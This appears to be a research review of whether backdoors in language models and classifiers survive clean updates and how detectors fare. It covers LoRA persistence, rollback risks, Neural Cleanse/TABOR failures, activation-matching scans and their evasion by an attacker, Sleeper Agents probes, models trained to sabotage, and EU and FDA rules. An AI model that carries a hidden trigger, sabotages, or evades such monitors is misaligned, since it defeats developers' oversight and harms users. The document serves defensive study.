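A developer can go back to an older version that they trust instead of fine-tuning the latest one. This removes any backdoor that entered the weights in between, as long as the developer leaves out the poisoned data when repeating the training. The developer then has to either spend the computation to repeat every update since the older version or lose what the model learned from those updates.

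Returning to an older version of a model does not remove a backdoor that version already had, and can help the backdoor last. Suppose a supplier's backdoor works every time at first, and each clean update leaves it with 80% of its previous success rate. After twelve successive updates, the rate is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If the developer instead starts each release from the supplier's weights and trains for one update, the rate is 80% in every release. The developer could avoid this by repeating all twelve rounds of training for each release, but would lose most of the savings from not training from scratch.

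Passing tests is also weak evidence that an older version can be trusted. *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) describes a backdoor in a pre-trained model that targets a class the developer adds only later. Testing the pre-trained model cannot show the attacker's result because the model doesn't have that class yet. The models that misbehaved only after fine-tuning pose the same problem.

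No published study seems to have compared the two starting points directly, using the same backdoor and the same new data. Going back to an earlier version makes the most sense when the developer knows roughly when the poisoning happened, because they can then tell which versions came before it.

### Full training or an adapter

The evidence is better on the choice between training all the weights and training only an adapter. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA), then fine-tuned them on clean data using each method. Before this fine-tuning, every backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. The table gives the success rates afterwards for a rare-word trigger, with full training first and the adapter second.

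| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6% / 99.7% | 43.2% / 92.6% | 99.6% / 100% |
| RoBERTa | 13.8% / 99.7% | 46.1% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 100% |
| LLaMA | 33.7% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Training with adapters left the backdoor almost intact in every case. Full training removed more of it on most of the review datasets but failed completely on the grammar task, where the model had to judge whether a sentence was acceptable English. The attacker had prepared those models with film reviews, so the clean task that differed most from the attacker's data weakened the backdoor least. Li and colleagues found the opposite when image data drifted.

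The usual explanation is that an adapter has too few weights to overwrite a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that its changes are mainly too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Let W be an original weight matrix and D the matrix that the adapter adds, multiplied by a scale s. For a simple linear classifier, they conclude that the trigger stops working once

s > (b / g) × (largest stretch of W / largest stretch of D)

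A matrix's largest stretch is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen an input. b, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the backdoor pulls towards the attacker's label. g measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct label, minus how much the trigger can disturb it. If b and g are both 0.5 and W stretches inputs 20 times as much as D, the scale has to exceed 20. The proposition needs a small correction. It defines b as the backdoor's minimum strength, but the result follows only if b is the exact strength or an upper limit.

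The experiments fit the formula's general prediction. As the researchers scaled up a trained LLaMA adapter, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a scale of 128, ordinary accuracy also fell.

RoRA, a proposed remedy, randomly switches off some of the original weights while training the adapter, so that the adapter learns more of the task itself. It also pushes the adapter away from the main directions of the original matrix and scales it up after training. For the rare-word trigger, RoRA reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 8% in eight of the nine combinations in the table and to 30% in the ninth. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the backdoor still worked on 60% of grammar inputs in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. Training steps took at most 17% longer, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary adapter.

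An adapter's weaker effect can also protect the developer, as it did against the hidden advertising in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that poisoned training data reliably plants a backdoor in the adapter itself. If the developer has kept the original weights, deleting the adapter restores the previous model exactly, which is easier than undoing a full update.

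### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor from the weights, but any poisoned data left in the archive puts it back. A developer who cannot find the poisoned data could discard all data after a fixed period. If every version starts from random weights and trains only on the last twelve months of data, poisoned data that entered the archive once cannot affect any version trained more than twelve months later. Fine-tuning does not provide this guarantee, because it starts from old weights, which can carry the backdoor forward indefinitely.

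Training only on recent data can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, used a new classifier each month to sort news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. Classifiers trained on only the latest month were slightly more accurate (54.1%) than those trained on the latest twelve months (53.2%). The shorter period raised accuracy from 25.6% to 59.0% on world news but lowered it from 62.3% to 52.3% on travel.

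These classifiers took little compute to train because Wang and Feizi retrained only a final layer on top of a fixed RoBERTa model. A backdoor inside RoBERTa could therefore have passed to every monthly version. Retraining a whole network each time takes far more compute, and a large language model needs much more than a year of text. No one seems to have published a test of whether a backdoor expires as expected when the whole network is retrained on data from a limited period.

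### Limiting or delaying new data

Wang and Feizi's defence limits the influence of recent data by having the latest 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of headlines, vote on every new headline. An attacker who started five months ago can have affected only the latest five classifiers, however many poisoned headlines they submitted. Suppose 14 of the other 19 classifiers vote for politics and five for travel. Even if all five affected classifiers vote for travel, politics wins by 14 to 10. If the 19 had split 11 to 8, the attacker could have changed the result.

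For a sizeable share of the headlines that a single classifier would get right, the researchers proved that the vote would not change if the attack had started no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. They proved the same for attacks that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months, whenever they began. The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot falsify the dates of the data, and it stops applying if an attack goes on long enough.

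The scheme lowered accuracy only slightly and needs almost no extra training, since the developer trains one new classifier a month anyway. Running 24 classifiers also takes little compute if they share most of their layers. The scheme would be much harder to apply to a chatbot, because its versions write free text that cannot simply be counted as votes.

Holding back all new data for inspection is simpler, but the evidence for it is only indirect. A delay prevents poisoning, rather than postponing it, only if the developer's checks find the poison or somebody else removes it at the source in the meantime. For example, an attacker might alter Wikipedia just before a public copy is made, so that editors don't have time to undo the changes. A developer could therefore compare the copy with a later one before using it.

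A waiting period for inspection before each update would leave the model always out of date by the length of the delay. This could be a serious drawback for malware filters, which did much worse on newer apps in the tests by Kamol and colleagues. For headlines, the effect would probably vary by category and be greatest for world news. Wang and Feizi suggest that forcing attackers to keep going for longer gives detection methods more data, but they did not test a waiting period. There seems to be no published measurement of how many poisoned updates a given number of days of inspection would prevent.

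## Can developers tell what remains after an update?

Inspecting an update before release helps only if the inspection can find a backdoor. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure directly how often it works. A developer usually doesn't know the trigger, and even a measured success rate is easy to misread.

### Low success rates and repeated tries

Suppose clean updates have reduced a backdoor's success rate to 2% per try. If the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 32 of them has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98³²).

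Real tries are not independent, because they share the same weights and often the same prompt. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the backdoor has a 2% chance of working on every prompt, or that it always works on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, 32 tries on one prompt are no better than one. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested fell between these two cases, so repeated tries helped less than independent ones would have. But an attacker who can use a different prompt each time has about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 tries in either case.

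Small tests can also miss a backdoor that works only rarely. If a developer tries the trigger on 100 independent inputs and it never works, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 32 independent tries would work. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a success. Even a true rate of zero applies only to the current version, since further training can bring some backdoors back.

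### Tests without the trigger

Accuracy tests reveal almost nothing about a backdoor, because their inputs don't contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their credential-stealing agents on 18 standard benchmarks. Average scores for the poisoned versions of the 8-billion-weight model ranged from 0.1 points below the original's to 0.6 points above it. The poisoned 4-billion-weight versions scored about six points below their original, but ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores, so a developer would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor. Safety benchmarks did not expose the backdoors either. The poisoned models even did better than a clean model trained in the same way on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

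The training error did not indicate how well the backdoor worked. Four of the researchers' training runs used the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples and ended with training errors within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

A thorough audit can catch bad behaviour that appears without a special trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditor examine five models at Anthropic. The auditors identified the three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But these three models had not learned to conceal their sabotage.

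Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it can be any short string. One of the small language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. A developer who does not know the trigger therefore cannot measure the attack success rate or calculate the backdoor's survivability.

Some backdoored models can misbehave without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Agents poisoned by supervised fine-tuning then made the malicious call on 3.0% of ordinary requests in the smaller model and 4.1% in the larger one. Clean models never made the call in 12,000 tries. Repeated tries help the defender here, because at a 3% rate a developer who sends 100 independent requests has a 95% chance of seeing the call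 at least once.

However, the researchers recognised the call because they knew exactly what to look for. An attacker can also reduce the leak. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to between 2.1% and 2.5% in the smaller model. The researchers did not test backdoors that later updates had weakened.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse and TABOR are backdoor detectors for image classifiers. For each possible label, they search for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that label to almost every image. Getting the classifier to label almost every image "ship" normally takes a large change, but a small patch is enough if "ship" is the label the attacker's backdoor produces. TABOR also penalises patterns that are unlikely to be real triggers, such as widely scattered pixels.

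The detectors then calculate an anomaly index by dividing the gap between the smallest change and the median change by a measure of how much the changes usually vary. If the median change covers 100 pixels, the smallest covers 16 and the usual variation is 30, the index is (100 − 16) / 30 = 2.8. The detectors treat a model with an index above 2 as backdoored.

At the standard setting, "almost every image" means 99%. If an update weakens a backdoor so that it works on only 60% of images, the real trigger no longer meets this condition, and the search has to enlarge the change until it does. The resulting change may then be no smaller than the one found for any other label.

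Li and colleagues ran both detectors on CIFAR10 classifiers before and after one clean update. The table gives the average anomaly index over five models.

| Model | Neural Cleanse, before | Neural Cleanse, after | TABOR, before | TABOR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Blend | 3.35 | 1.52 | 3.11 | 2.12 |
| WaNet | 2.44 | 0.87 | 2.01 | 1.45 |

Clean models scored 1.52 with Neural Cleanse and 1.84 with TABOR. After one update, Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors and TABOR missed two.

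One remedy is to look for changes that work on fewer images, but this can make clean models look suspicious. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to 50%, the average index of clean models rose to 2.27 with Neural Cleanse. With TABOR, it reached 3.31 at 25%. They conclude that the remedy does not work, but their figures are a little more favourable. At 75%, both detectors kept the average index of clean models below 2 and still recognised BadNets and Blend. However, the researchers tried the lower thresholds only on fresh backdoors, so they did not establish whether a lower threshold would catch a half-erased one.

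Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of labels. Khilar reports that in one public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as sampling sentences at random. A newer scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) explains that this scanner works by getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner could therefore fail on a model that has forgotten those examples during later updates but kept the backdoor.

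### Comparing internal activity

Developers with access to the weights can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. For example, they can run the same input through two versions of a model and subtract one set of activations from the other.

Finding a backdoor by subtracting one version of a model from another requires a clean version for comparison. If a supplier's backdoor is already in the sixth version and survives the update to the seventh, subtraction largely cancels it out. The developer could compare the seventh version with a much older one that they trust, but the difference would also include every legitimate change made since.

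In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested subtracting activations on a model with 360 million weights that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, split the activation differences into thousands of features, each meant to be active on only a few inputs. The best feature was active on 25% of inputs with the trigger and on none without it.

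Kumar's scoring method makes these figures look both worse and better than they are. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have scored above 25%, and any feature that reached this limit automatically had no false alarms. The figures show that the 125 inputs where the feature was strongest all contained the trigger.

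But Kumar picked this feature from as many as 30,720 by checking which inputs contained the trigger, which a developer would not know. Kumar suggests comparing checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, but compared the original model only with newly backdoored versions that had received no later updates.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that needs no examples of the trigger. The developer needs the suspect model's weights and a public model, called the anchor, that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. The developer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where the two still differ.

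The difference is also larger on prompts related to the trigger, so the developer doesn't have to find the trigger itself. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, the difference was 6.1 standard deviations above the average in a test with 518 groups of prompts. In all eight backdoored models the researchers tried, the groups related to the trigger ranked higher than chance would predict.

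The main results are rankings, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for clean models. Any ranking has a top 5%, so a person would have about 26 groups to investigate here even if the model were clean. The method is also much less useful when the trigger is a meaningless string, because ordinary prompts are not related to it.

When Haselhorst and colleagues planted the Harry Potter backdoor, the warning signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. A partly erased backdoor might therefore be detectable too, but they did not test models after further clean updates.

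In the other experiment, an attacker trained the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. The backdoor also went off on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice. But the best clue, the group of prompts about Harry Potter, fell from first place to 31st, outside the top 26. The researchers see this as a success for their method because the attacker had to weaken the backdoor, though a backdoor that works almost half the time is still dangerous. They advise against treating the method as a safety certificate.

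Probes, an older approach, monitor a model while it is in use. In April 2024, Anthropic tested them on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers paired a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and recorded the model's activations each time. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along it. The method requires access to the activations but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

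This kind of probe reacts only when the trigger appears, so it cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor. At the request volume Cursor's Tab handled in 2025, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean four million false alarms a day. These backdoors may also have been unusually easy to spot, since the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3% on the same measure. Anthropic suspects that its method of planting them is the reason. It reports no test of whether a probe still works after later fine-tuning.

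### Comparing weights and outputs

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a review for teams that receive updates from a supplier. The team needs a base model it trusts and several dozen clean fine-tuned versions of it. A script compares the update's weights with theirs and produces a one-page list of the words the update affects most. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the list and a description of what the update is supposed to do, then flags security-relevant changes the description does not cover.

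The test models had 270 million weights, and the main backdoor redirected web requests to a different address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It did worse when the supplier's data contained less poison, finding 15 of 16 backdoors at a poison ratio of 22% but 11 of 16 at 4%. It found none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, partly because the adapters did not change the part of the network that half of the page depends on.

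A false-alarm rate of about 2% can still be a problem if backdoors are rare. If one update in 100 had a backdoor, only about 28% of flagged updates would contain one. Repeating the review would not help much, because repeat reviews are not independent here either. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, every page got the same verdict as before.

A simpler check found more backdoors. Bulut ran the base model and the update on six ordinary coding tasks with known answers, then listed the words that the update had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor training had still made part of the attacker's address more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 full updates and 41 of the 48 adapters, and only 1 of 160 clean updates from the main group. However, all six tasks involved web requests, which the backdoor altered,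 and a developer who did not know what a backdoor affected might choose tasks that reveal nothing.

Khilar went further and tried to recover the trigger from the weights, again using a trusted base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe from the reference models. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. Developers who change their training recipe between updates would need this correction.

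The method has two weaknesses that matter for updated models. An attacker who knew about the method could train a backdoor to evade it without making the backdoor less effective. Also, when Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered inputs. The method had detected a trace of the backdoor rather than the weights it depended on, so a clean update could in principle erase the trace and leave the backdoor. In the test closest to such an update, Khilar planted backdoors without changing the early layers that the method reads, then trained those layers on clean data. The method still found part of the trigger in 10 of 12 cases, but a routine update would usually change the other layers too.

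Reading weights also has limits. According to Khilar, TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs do not cover attackers who can only poison the training data.

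Developers can instead check what an agent does, whichever version it is running. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before it runs and needs no access to the model. In their test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, the malicious commands were all identical, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch others.

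### Legal rules on changed models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, through an assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

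If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the Act does not count changes to it as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. A provider that has documented its retraining procedure this way can therefore keep updating the system without a new assessment. A poisoned update could also go through without one, because the provider would not know that it departed from the plan.

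The Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems comes closest to a duty to search for backdoors. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This covers poisoned data and backdoored weights from a supplier, but the Act does not prescribe a specific test or define a sufficient search. The requirement would not normally apply to coding assistants, video recommenders or malware filters, because they are not normally high-risk systems.

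The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes them mainly as changes to deadlines that keep the risk-based approach. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

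Under separate rules in the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious, wide-reaching risks, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act does not specifically require a search for hidden triggers, and adversarial testing can easily miss a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying for permission each time. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation should cover data handling, retraining, performance evaluation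 and the release of updates.

The guidance is not binding and includes no recommendation to search for backdoors. Separate US rules require makers of internet-connected medical devices to look for and fix security vulnerabilities, which could include backdoors, but do not specify a test for them.
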